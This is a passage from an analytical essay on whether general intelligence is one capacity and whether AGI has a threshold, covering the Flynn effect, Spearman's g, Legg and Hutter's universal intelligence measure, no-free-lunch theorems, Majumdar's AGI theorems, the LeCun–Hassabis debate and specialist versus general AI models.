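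They also checked whether each test's gain was proportional to its loading on g, as it should be if the rise came only from an increase in one general capacity. A test with a loading of 0.8, for example, should gain twice as much as one with a loading of 0.4. The gains did not strictly fit this pattern, since performance tests rose more than their loadings implied and verbal tests rose less. An increase in one general capacity is therefore not the whole explanation, but this doesn't refute the one-capacity claim, because g might have risen while particular skills also changed.

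Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, asked the more basic question of whether a given score means the same thing in different generations. In the model behind such work, a person's expected score on test i is

τᵢ + λᵢη,

where η is the ability the test should measure, λᵢ is the loading, and τᵢ is a constant that is higher for easier tests. A test is *measurement invariant* if τᵢ and λᵢ are the same for both generations, so that two people with equal ability can expect equal scores whenever they were born. If τᵢ has gone up instead, people of the same ability now score higher. Practice at school with similar puzzles could do this.

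The data came from three Dutch test batteries, one of them spanning 1967 to 1999, and from two earlier studies by other researchers. Measurement invariance across generations proved "untenable", so at least part of the gain came from changes in how people responded to particular tests. Only some of the subtests were biased, however, so ability may also have risen. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects* reports a case in which invariance held, a recent fall in German students' fluid scores within a single decade.

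Falls in intelligence test scores have become common, and one review that *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites found them in seven European countries. A popular genetic explanation was that average ability was declining because people with lower scores had more children, and that better schools and nutrition might have hidden the decline for a while. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this explanation with the scores of Norwegian men born from 1962 to 1991, nearly all of whom took tests for compulsory military service.

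In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) compared the scores of brothers. Scores rose until the men born in 1975 and then fell, and the same rise and fall appeared between brothers. Genetic decline would lower the average from family to family but would not make a younger full brother score below an older one, because neither brother gets systematically better genes. Bratsberg and Rogeberg explain that the match depended on their method. A simple comparison of brothers showed a much smaller fall than a comparison of families. The two agreed fully only after corrections for birth order, for the tendency of very high or low scorers to have more average brothers, and for missing scores among men whose brothers had scored badly. The corrections are reasonable, and the turning point appeared without them. The study rules out a genetic explanation fairly convincingly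 but does not identify the environmental cause.

One possible explanation for the decline is the test itself. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that Norwegian scores fell sharply in arithmetic and vocabulary, and that Storsve and colleagues blamed digital calculating tools and an outdated word list. If they are right, the young men had lost a skill their society had largely handed over to machines, and an examiner who allowed calculators might have found no fall in arithmetic. The comparison between generations would then depend on the tools, which the independence claim rules out.

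### The general factor outside the West

The pattern Spearman found may not be limited to schooled Europeans and Americans. In *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations* (2019), Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham applied the same factor analysis to 97 sets of test results from 52,340 people in 31 countries. A single factor emerged clearly in 71 of the sets. Another 23 had several correlated factors, and one higher factor accounted for what those factors had in common. On average, the first factor explained about 46% of the variation, close to the usual figure in Western samples.

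This is the best evidence against a strong cultural reading of g, which holds that g is a by-product of Western schools. The evidence is limited because everyone in such a data set has taken a series of tests, and psychologists find it easier to test pupils and townspeople than herders. People like Luria's villagers, who would not sort wool, are the most likely to be missing.

Even with perfect coverage, the result would be compatible with everything Luria and Flynn reported. Correlations do not depend on a group's average score, so Kpelle adults' scores could show a strong general factor even if they averaged 33% on problems that students nearly always solved. The study therefore supports the one-capacity claim only in the limited sense that test scores are positively correlated almost everywhere. It provides no evidence about independence, scaling or a threshold.

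### Large models as cultural technologies

Luria's students had learned to sort objects into categories that earlier generations had worked out and written down. Language models learn from the same written record, and one influential account treats them as a way of using it. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that people should think of large models less as intelligent agents than as something like writing, print, markets or bureaucracies. Cosma Shalizi, a co-author, explains in a 2025 blog post that ideas pass from one mind to another through some outside form, such as speech or diagrams, and that a cultural technology changes how they pass.

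Their comparison with markets explains what models add to a library. A price compresses what thousands of producers and buyers know into one number, which loses most of the detail but lets a stranger act on that knowledge. Similarly, a model compresses an enormous body of text into estimates of which words follow which, and people can use it to do things with the text that a catalogue can't, such as turning a dense argument into plain prose. On this account, someone who gets a chatbot's help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. The people companies pay to rate a model's answers also contribute, as do users, who must know what to ask.

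Henry Farrell and his co-authors contrast this with what people and other animals do. An agent acts on a changing world, builds models of it, revises them as evidence comes in and sets itself new goals. Farrell and his co-authors hold that large models do none of these things and that scaling "won't change this", though they expect the models to have large effects. Farrell and Shalizi repeated in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Farrell and his co-authors concede, however, that an artificial system could in principle acquire these capacities one day, since human brains have them.

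If they are right, a model's abilities are historically situated, because they come directly from what particular societies happened to write down and put online. But learning from the record of other people's thinking cannot by itself disqualify a system from being intelligent, since on Vygotsky and Luria's theory people acquire their higher abilities that way too. The argument therefore has to rest on the other half of the contrast, the failure to revise beliefs against evidence. That part of the account is dated, because by 2026 developers routinely ran large models in software that let the models take an action, see the result and try something else. One could reply that the software does the revising and the model only supplies text. In that case "agent" describes the model and its tools together, as the relational view would lead us to expect.

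### The twins who called a cow a bow

The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu challenges the threshold claim by examining the tasks an AGI would have to perform. In a 2025 essay for The Hinternet, he took up a common definition of AGI as a system that can perform "any intellectual task that a human can do". He found in March 2025 that ChatGPT was good with Russian and Latin but made things up about Karakalpak, a Turkic language with about 870,000 speakers, mostly in Uzbekistan. Humans speak Karakalpak, so ChatGPT was not yet AGI by that definition. He fully expected this gap to close by 2027.

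Karakalpak blends gradually into neighbouring languages, and there could be a village whose speech nobody has classified. Speaking as people do there is also a human task. Smith-Ruiu argues that a system can't be credited with this task just because engineers could quickly adapt it to the village. By that reasoning, a system that knew only English would already count as general, since engineers could adapt it to Russian. He sees only a political difference between the two cases, because Russian has been the language of an empire and the village's speech has not. His smaller example is five-year-old twins who start calling cows "bows" to see their mother's reaction. There are endless games like this, most of them nameless, and a list of "any" human task would have to include them all. Any announcement that a machine can do everything on the list is therefore arbitrary.

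Readers objected, and he conceded two points in a follow-up in The Hinternet. He accepted that defenders of AGI should speak of a system "capable in principle of learning" any intellectual task, as a linguist could learn the village's language. He also admitted that he had dropped the word "intellectual", which is why his argument included the twins. But he defended the omission because he doubts that people ever perform purely intellectual tasks. A boy who wins a mental arithmetic contest, for example, is also excited and wants to win.

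The first concession matters more than he allows. A system could have a general ability to learn tasks even if the list of tasks is endless, just as a person can be able to read without having read every book. So the original argument counts against a threshold defined by tasks already mastered, but not against the claim that there is one capacity. The words "in principle" still raise a similar difficulty. A linguist might need a year in the village and a patient host to learn the language. Would a machine that needed ten years of recordings also count as able to learn it? Someone has to choose a limit, because the facts about the village don't determine one.

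### Chess without human games, and new theorems

Both arguments rely on human practice, so machines that learned without human examples are an obvious test. The classic case is AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018. They gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but no human games. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search procedure used those estimates to choose moves. The system played against itself, at first more or less at random, and each result corrected the network's estimates. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 games and lost 6.

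AlphaZero's skill did not come from reorganising what people had recorded, so machine ability need not be borrowed from human culture. This does not contradict Farrell and colleagues, who wrote about large models trained on human text and images and set aside other kinds of AI, which include AlphaZero. AlphaZero did depend on people to invent chess, fix its rules and decide that checkmate wins, which is why it could score its own attempts millions of times. Because those rules give chess a fixed extent, unlike Karakalpak, Smith-Ruiu's argument does not apply to AlphaZero either. DeepMind used one method for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each, so AlphaZero is no evidence that skill at chess carries over to Go.

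New mathematics is a harder case for the cultural account, because it comes from models that did learn from human writing. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which was also behind its claim the month before about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anyone can rerun these checks without trusting OpenAI, although a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. The other results lack such proofs, and according to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that they could contain errors. Outsiders also cannot rerun the unreleased model to see how much help it had.

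A correct proof of a new theorem cannot be a copy of something in the training data. It could still be a new combination of recorded ideas, which Farrell and colleagues hoped for when they wrote that large models might find patterns invisible to any particular human. Their account is more vulnerable in its prediction that such models would be least accurate in situations that were rare or absent in their data, because unsolved problems are a clear example. To test the prediction, mathematicians would need to know how many problems the model attempted as well as how many it solved.

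They would also need to know how the model learned. If it improved by trying out proofs and keeping those that a checker such as Lean accepted, part of its skill came from practice against a fixed rule for success, as AlphaZero's did, and not from anything people had written. No such checker exists for questions like whether the twins' mother was amused.

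## Attempts to define intelligence over all possible tasks

Villagers' riddles, IQ tests and even AlphaZero's chess are tasks that people devised. A measure that covered every possible task might spare us from choosing among them, and the independence claim might hold after all. Legg and Hutter (2007) made the strongest attempt at such a measure in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and noticed that many describe someone achieving goals in surroundings they don't fully know. They condensed these into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed that as an equation.

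### Universal intelligence

In this theory, an agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, but a player who keeps track of the results may discover that the coins are biased and change the guess. Almost any game, test or job fits this form, so an environment is in effect a task.

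The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σₑ 2^(−K(e)) × V(π, e).

V(π, e) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment e, and Legg and Hutter include only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1. The sum covers the infinitely many such environments that a computer could simulate. K(e) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(e)) is the environment's weight. It halves with every extra bit, so it is 1/1,024 for a shortest program of 10 bits and about a millionth for one of 20 bits.

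The weights must be unequal because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same share. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One reason for doubt is that the weights favour agents that expect a simple world, whether or not the world they will work in is simple.

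The equation ranks some agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by 2^(−K), and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

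No program can compute K in general, so no computer could run AIXI and nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score, but suggested that humans might not come far above some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in handling human senses. A threshold at "the human level" would therefore have no known position on this scale.

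A high score on Legg and Hutter's measure would show breadth, but not whether that breadth comes from a single capacity. Legg and Hutter care only about performance, so they accept an agent that earns its score by looking up answers in an impossibly large table.

### The computer behind the equation

The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, the *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose agent P earns the full reward in environment 1, agent Q earns the full reward in environment 2, and neither earns anything in any other environment. If the shortest program for environment 1 is 1 bit long and the one for environment 2 is 10 bits long, P scores 2⁻¹ = 0.5 and Q scores 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. On a machine where the two lengths are swapped, P scores about 0.001 and Q scores 0.5. Changing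 the machine takes P's score from 512 times Q's to 1/512 of it, even though the agents are the same.

The usual defence is that K hardly depends on the machine. Any reference machine can run programs written for another if it first reads a translator, so changing the machine lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of the translator. An extra 100 bits hardly matter in a program a million bits long. But K is an exponent in the equation, so 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Short programs also get most of the weight, and a translator may be longer than they are.

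Legg and Hutter conceded that a new reference machine could change agents' relative intelligence, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for some reference machines AIXI scores almost nothing while other agents score nearly 1.

They define an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever ("hell") and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever ("heaven"). They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment, say, 99.9% of the weight. AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards. A similar construction brings any computable agent, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum score.

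The choice of machine can also make AIXI act badly, since AIXI uses the same weights to decide what to do. Leike and Hutter describe weights that make AIXI expect to get no reward ever again if it departs from some arbitrary routine. As long as the routine brings in a little reward, AIXI sticks to it and never finds out that the expectation was wrong. A system that only predicts, by contrast, sees the right answer whatever it guesses, so bad weights cause only a limited number of mistakes.

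These machines are obviously rigged, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. A defender of universal intelligence could exclude them, but would need a definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010 by imagining that machines simulate one another, with short translators more likely than long ones, and asking which machines would come up most often in the long run. The calculation has no stable answer. Another proposal is to admit only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone has to choose the standard. This rule might not exclude the rigged machines either, because Leike and Hutter's figures imply that the translators can be short in both directions if the routine is simple.

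A more modest solution is to choose questions for which the choice of machine matters less. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which Legg and Hutter discuss, asks people to continue sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). It includes only sequences whose best explanation is much simpler than any other. The test gave sensible results with people, but it covers only letter patterns.

Across all computable environments, no agent always does at least as well as another and sometimes better. If one did, its higher ranking would also survive any change of weights. Leike and Hutter prove that whenever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards one choice for ever after and punishes the other. In Legg and Hutter's example, a stranger points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands over each one if the player says "yes", but shoots anyone who says it at the thirteenth. An intelligent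 player has learnt to say "yes" by then, while a player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive. A measure that includes more kinds of task has more room for tasks like this one.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, sees a more fundamental problem than the weights. In his view, Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as a property of software, as does François Chollet, whose measure also uses Kolmogorov complexity. But a program's success depends on the hardware that runs it and on the environment, which includes the people who judge the result. If f₁ is the program, f₂ the hardware and f₃ the environment, the outcome is f₃(f₂(f₁)), which f₁ alone does not determine. This position is very close to the relational view.

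Bennett calls one system more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other does and some more. This comparison doesn't require weighting the tasks, but it leaves P and Q unranked, since each does something the other can't. His standard for AGI, adapting at least as generally as a human scientist, is reasonable but is his own choice.

### No free lunch

We could try giving all tasks equal weight instead of favouring simple ones. This is possible for a finite set of learning problems, but it makes every learner equally good. For example, three points that each have the label 0 or 1 can be labelled in 2³ = 8 ways, so there are eight possible functions. The table compares two learners that use opposite rules to guess the third label from the first two.

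| Labels seen | Functions that fit | "Repeat the second label" is right for | "Switch the second label" is right for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 011 | 010 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 |

Each rule is right for four of the eight functions, or 50%. No rule can do better, because two functions always fit the labels seen so far, and they differ on the third label.

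This is a small case of a *no-free-lunch theorem*. In the mid-1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all problems with two labels. In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready proved a counterpart for optimisation, the search for the best of many possible solutions. People who doubt that intelligence can be general, including Yann LeCun, often cite these results. Majumdar uses them to argue that "able to learn anything" cannot define AGI.

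Legg and Hutter had already responded to the objection that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. They replied that the theorem does not apply to their measure because they do not weight all environments equally. This is correct, but the measure then depends on the weights, which depend on the reference machine.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give a better reply: equal weights poorly describe the problems people actually have. Nearly every possible data set looks like a record of coin tosses, with no pattern to learn. The share of strings of a given length that a program can shorten by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k), so fewer than two in a million can be shortened by even 20 bits. An average over all data sets is therefore almost entirely an average over noise.

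Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real photographs and data tables far more than random labels could be compressed. They also took tables on subjects such as airline delays and online clicks and turned each row into a small picture, with one pixel per column. A network designed for photographs learned these tables well, although the pictures did not look like anything. Its bias toward simple patterns accounted for nearly all of this success. The language model GPT-3 had a similar bias. When the researchers gave it number sequences generated by formulas, the probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula became more complicated. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random settings tended to produce simple sequences.

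Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle a wide range of real problems. This refutes the no-free-lunch argument against general learning, but it does not establish the one-capacity claim. The experiments show that one *method* works on many kinds of data, as AlphaZero's did on three board games, but not that learning about airline delays helps predict clicks. The range of problems also has limits. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, fail at some simple recursive problems because they can do only a fixed amount of computation for each input.

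The finding also doesn't make Legg and Hutter's weights independent of the choice of machine. Compressing the labels of a large data set can save far more bits than a program that translates between machines takes up, so real data count as simple on any ordinary machine. But ranking agents requires the exact weights of environments with short programs, and the translator's length is enough to affect those weights.

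### What Majumdar's theorems prove

The formula in Majumdar's January 2026 preprint requires someone to choose the tasks, the distribution that weights them, the scoring and the budget. A system must then meet nine requirements. The first is breadth, which means reaching a pass mark on all but a share δ of the tasks, weighted by that distribution. The system must also adapt within a task, transfer what it learns, combine skills, cope with specified disturbances, pursue goals stated in general terms, benefit from tools, judge its own chances of success accurately and respect constraints.

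Several of the theorems follow almost directly from these definitions, including those on verdicts that reverse when the distribution changes and on an agent's worst task. So does the theorem that no definition that leaves out the distribution can agree with Majumdar's for every distribution. They all hold because an average depends on what goes into it. Someone who thinks that AGI is absolute would accept the proofs but reject the definition.

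Majumdar's claim that small shifts in the tasks can destroy AGI status can be made more precise. Suppose a system fails a share f of the tasks, which is below the limit δ, and a share η of the weight then moves onto a task it fails. Its failure rate becomes (1 − η)f + η, which exceeds δ once η is greater than (δ − f)/(1 − f). If δ is 5%, a system that fails 1% of tasks loses its status after a shift of about 4%, while one that fails 4.9% loses it after a shift of about 0.1%. A tiny shift therefore destroys the status only of systems that were barely passing, as with any pass mark.

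Two other results prove less than Majumdar takes them to. According to the robustness theorem, a guarantee fails as soon as a disturbance harms any share of the tasks. The proof works only if the guarantee allows no failures, and a disturbance that spoils 1% of tasks does not break a guarantee that allows for 5%. The transfer theorem limits the average gap between a system's score on n practice tasks and its expected score on fresh ones to √(2I/n), where I is the amount of information the trained system retains about the practice tasks. If I is small, practice scores should on average be a good guide to scores on fresh tasks. Majumdar concludes nearly the opposite, that practice scores cannot reliably show broad transfer. The theorem also does not limit transfer to new kinds of task, because the fresh tasks come from the same distribution as the practice tasks.

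Majumdar's boldest claim, derived from Rice's theorem, is that no computable procedure can certify AGI. Under the theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single procedure can correctly sort every program into the two groups. This is because a program may run for ever, and no general method can tell whether it will stop. But Majumdar's agents have a limited budget. If the time limit forces every attempt to end, a tester with enough time can run the system on every task in a finite list and use the scores to determine whether it qualifies as AGI.

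If a family of tasks is infinite, testing a random sample works nearly as well as testing every task would. A system that fails 2% of tasks would fail about 20 in a sample of 1,000, give or take four or five, which is far below the 50 that a 5% tolerance allows. The result would be in doubt only for systems with a failure rate very close to 5%.

Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a method that is right about every program, so a proof about a particular program may still be possible. Majumdar therefore goes too far in concluding that a plan for AI to improve itself makes no sense if it relies on the system certifying its own generality. Such a system would need to judge only the successor it had built.

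### From "relative" to "no threshold"

Majumdar also argues that predicting when AGI will arrive is a category error, because no threshold is independent of the task distribution. That premise is fair, but it does not follow that there is no threshold. The boiling point of water depends on air pressure and is about 30 °C lower on top of Everest than at sea level, but at any given pressure water still boils at a definite temperature. A threshold for AGI could likewise depend on the task distribution and still exist, and people could still find it.

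Majumdar's breadth requirement is itself a threshold. If people agree on 1,000 equally weighted tasks, a pass mark for each, a day of computing time per task and a tolerance of 5%, the first system to pass 950 tasks will do so on a particular date. Forecasting that date is therefore not a category error, although the forecast may be wrong.

People would still have chosen the number 950. The line would be like a boiling point only if something about the systems changed sharply there, and none of these theorems is relevant to whether it does.

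A sharp gap in the scores would not be enough to establish a threshold for general intelligence. Leike and Hutter describe a reference machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where the first action decides between heaven and hell. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. Agents on opposite sides of this gap may differ only in their first move, so the gap would not necessarily separate general minds from narrow ones.

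Relativity takes away a privileged choice of tasks, and counting only the tasks that come up in the actual world does not restore one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents do better on Earth than Hutter's universal agent because they start with a good deal of knowledge about it. Google's driving system, for example, would drive better than the universal agent but do worse in environments unrelated to driving. The actual world does not settle how much driving should count, and a taxi company and a mathematics department would be right to weight the same tasks differently.

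The loss matters less if many reasonable weightings lead to the same verdict. Suppose a system fails 20 of the 1,000 tasks. If no task may have more than 0.2% of the weight, which is twice an equal share, the failed tasks can have at most 4% in total, and the system passes under every allowed weighting. If the limit is 0.3%, they can have up to 6%, and the system would fail under some weightings. It also matters which tasks the system fails. Twenty unrelated failures might bother few people. But if they were the only twenty tasks that involve planning weeks ahead, someone who needed a planner would have good reason to reject both the limit on weights and the verdict.

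## Whether humans are general, and whether specialised systems win

A public quarrel in December 2025 was also about the difference between all possible tasks and the tasks people care about. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that humans are specialists who wrongly believe they are general. Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. In February 2026 LeCun made his case at length in the preprint by Goldfeder and colleagues, which he co-wrote.

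Hassabis and LeCun disagree less about present technology. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Hassabis as calling today's systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun agreed. The Decoder reported that by May Hassabis believed AGI was possible within five years. LeCun's objection doesn't depend on when machines match humans, because he denies that matching humans would make them general.

### Magnus Carlsen's chess

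People usually call humans general for one of two reasons. One is that an ordinary educated adult can plan, move about, handle objects and think abstractly. The other is that for almost any skill, from plumbing to advanced mathematics, someone can become good at it with training. Goldfeder and colleagues think both arguments are circular because each defines generality by what humans do and then concludes that humans are general. They argue that evolution tuned people for survival in the physical world. Walking feels easier to us than chess, but it is harder to get a machine to do (Moravec's paradox). People also lack some abilities that other animals have, such as navigating by echo, which bats do well and people do badly if at all.

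Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player ever. Computers beat him easily, and writing a program that can do so is no longer especially difficult. They conclude in the preprint that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun said on the podcast that computers win because chess rewards searching a huge tree of possible moves, which people don't have the memory to do.

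The example does show that "good at chess" means good compared with somebody, but this is just as true of the computers. Nobody knows what perfect chess looks like, so the best program is good only in comparison with the opponents it has beaten. The standard that the preprint calls objective is therefore also a comparison, just with a different group of players.

It is less clear that Carlsen's losses show that humans are specialists, since a pupil who comes second in every subject is not narrow. Showing that people are narrow would require tasks they can't learn at all, and echolocation is a better example than chess.

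Hassabis answered that it is remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This seems to me the strongest objection to the preprint's claim that people adapt superbly *within* the range of tasks they evolved to address. Either that range is enormous and includes designing an airliner, or the claim is wrong.

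### Enough time, enough memory

Hassabis also accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter set out to measure. Hassabis calls a system general if its architecture could *learn* anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies, but he holds that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines (idealised computers that can run any program).

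Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans are neither universal nor general. They argue that even if the brain were Turing-complete in principle, its finite memory, time and attention would limit it to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Hassabis's argument depends heavily on the condition "given enough time", and chess again shows why the limits matter. With a pencil and unlimited paper, Carlsen could carry out a chess program's instructions by hand. At one step a second, a billion steps would take him about 32 years, while an ordinary processor would do them in about a second.

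A second problem is that a cheap computer with enough memory can also run any program, and nobody calls it generally intelligent. Learning requires finding the right program, which is much harder than running one, so Turing-completeness doesn't establish the generality that Hassabis infers from it.

The preprint's reply, however, can't show that humans are narrow in any way that a future machine would not be. Consider rules that give a yes or no answer for every combination of 300 yes-or-no inputs. Writing out a typical rule takes a table with 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No brain can store such a rule, and neither can any computer that anyone will ever build. Nearly all these rules are also patternless, like the random data sets that Goldblum and colleagues set aside in their answer to the no-free-lunch theorem, so failing to learn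 them is hardly a blind spot.

I think each side is about half right. Human abilities reach well beyond anything evolution could have selected for directly, so "specialised" is a misleading word for them. But nothing makes the human set of abilities the natural measure of generality, and a threshold set at the human level would reflect whatever is accidental in that set. The assessment also depends on whether tools count, since humans wrote the programs that beat Carlsen and are bad at chess only if they can't use a computer.

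### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, because a checklist of skills would never end and because a field progresses faster when it has something definite to measure.

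The preprint's definition covers "any task humans can do" in the body, but "anything important that we can do" in the abstract. The first version includes Smith-Ruiu's unclassified village language and the twins' game with cows and bows. The second requires someone to decide what is important. Both use human performance as the standard, although the preprint criticises rival definitions for being centred on humans.

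Speed of learning doesn't give us a single scale for ranking systems, because it depends on the unit we choose and on what the learner already knows. A program that masters a board game overnight by playing itself millions of times learns faster than a child if we count hours, but far more slowly if we count games. An Italian will usually learn Spanish sooner than a Korean will, but that is little evidence of who is the better learner. François Chollet's definition, the closest to SAI, at least accounts for prior knowledge and experience.

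Comparing how fast two systems learn means timing them on particular tasks, so we are back to an endless checklist, this time of things to learn. The choice of tasks would matter little if the fastest learner in one field were nearly always the fastest in the others. That would be good evidence that general intelligence is one capacity, but the preprint has no such measurements. It also expects adaptation to need many different models working together, which counts against that claim. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper from the same month, explicitly denies that general intelligence is a unified capacity. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and holds that any reduction of it would be arbitrary.

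"Utility" is supposed to keep useless tasks off the list. Goldfeder and colleagues admit they have not defined it. They mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates, but say their argument largely doesn't depend on the choice. I think it does, because "utility" is the task distribution in Majumdar's sense, and SAI leaves it unspecified. Investors and voters might well disagree about whether learning to design drugs is more useful than learning to look after frail people at home.

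### Proteins and programming contests

The preprint also predicts that, given limited resources, a system that concentrates on one task should beat a system that divides them among many, so predicting protein structures and doing laundry should be left to different AIs. Training a model on several tasks at once can make it worse at each of them when the tasks compete for its capacity, which is called negative transfer. The leading example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, which owed its accuracy to training and design choices made for that problem.

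AlphaFold shows how well a specialist can perform. It doesn't show that a generalist with the same resources would have done worse, since the preprint cites no such system for comparison. Goldfeder and colleagues also write that a generalist may match the specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different queries to different parts of the network. With that exception, almost any success by a general model could be counted as evidence for specialisation.

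OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison. To prepare for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), OpenAI gave o1, a general reasoning model, further training on programming problems. The specialised system, o1-ioi, also followed a procedure that its engineers had designed for the contest. It wrote 10,000 solutions to each part of a problem, grouped the programs that produced the same outputs, and ranked the groups to choose the 50 submissions the rules allow. The later model o3 had no such procedure.

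| | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score (out of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | |
| o1-ioi, with the contest procedure | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 395.64 |

The gold-medal line at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) was about 360 points. Specialising clearly helped o1, but three-quarters of its gain in rating on CodeForces, a website that runs programming contests, came from the hand-built procedure and a quarter from the extra training. The next general model, o3, then passed the specialised model by about as much as that model had passed o1. During training, o3 had developed its own method of checking its work, in which it wrote a slow but simple program and tested the fast one against it.

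The comparison between o3 and o1-ioi was unequal, because OpenAI trained o3 with far more computation than o1 and tested it on the IOI problems only after the event. The specialist, o1-ioi, did beat o1, which started from the same model, and an o3 tuned for contests might have beaten o3 too. So the prediction still holds when resources are roughly equal, but in this case the next general model overtook the specialist.

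o3's habit of checking itself also weakens an argument in the preprint against the language models behind today's general systems. These models produce text piece by piece. If each piece has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that n pieces are all right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, that is 37% after 100 pieces and about 0.004% after 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. A model that tests its program, finds the bug and fixes it breaks the second assumption.

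### Medical models in 2026

*LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models and found that general-purpose ones consistently beat those made for medicine, even though medicine's specialised vocabulary and vast literature should favour specialists. GPT-5.2 had the highest score, only 39.2%, which was well ahead of the best medical model. The paper concludes that medical models do a lot for their size, because MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Qwen3-14B, a general model with about half as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) as MedGemma, scored 15.4% on the same test, so MedGemma's result is poor evidence for specialising.

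These models differ in size, age and maker as well as in specialisation. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) controls for much of this by comparing medical models with the general models their developers started from, on questions about biomedical articles. The researchers expected the medical versions to do better. Only one pair differed significantly, and the general model scored higher in several pairs, so the test detected little benefit from the extra medical training.

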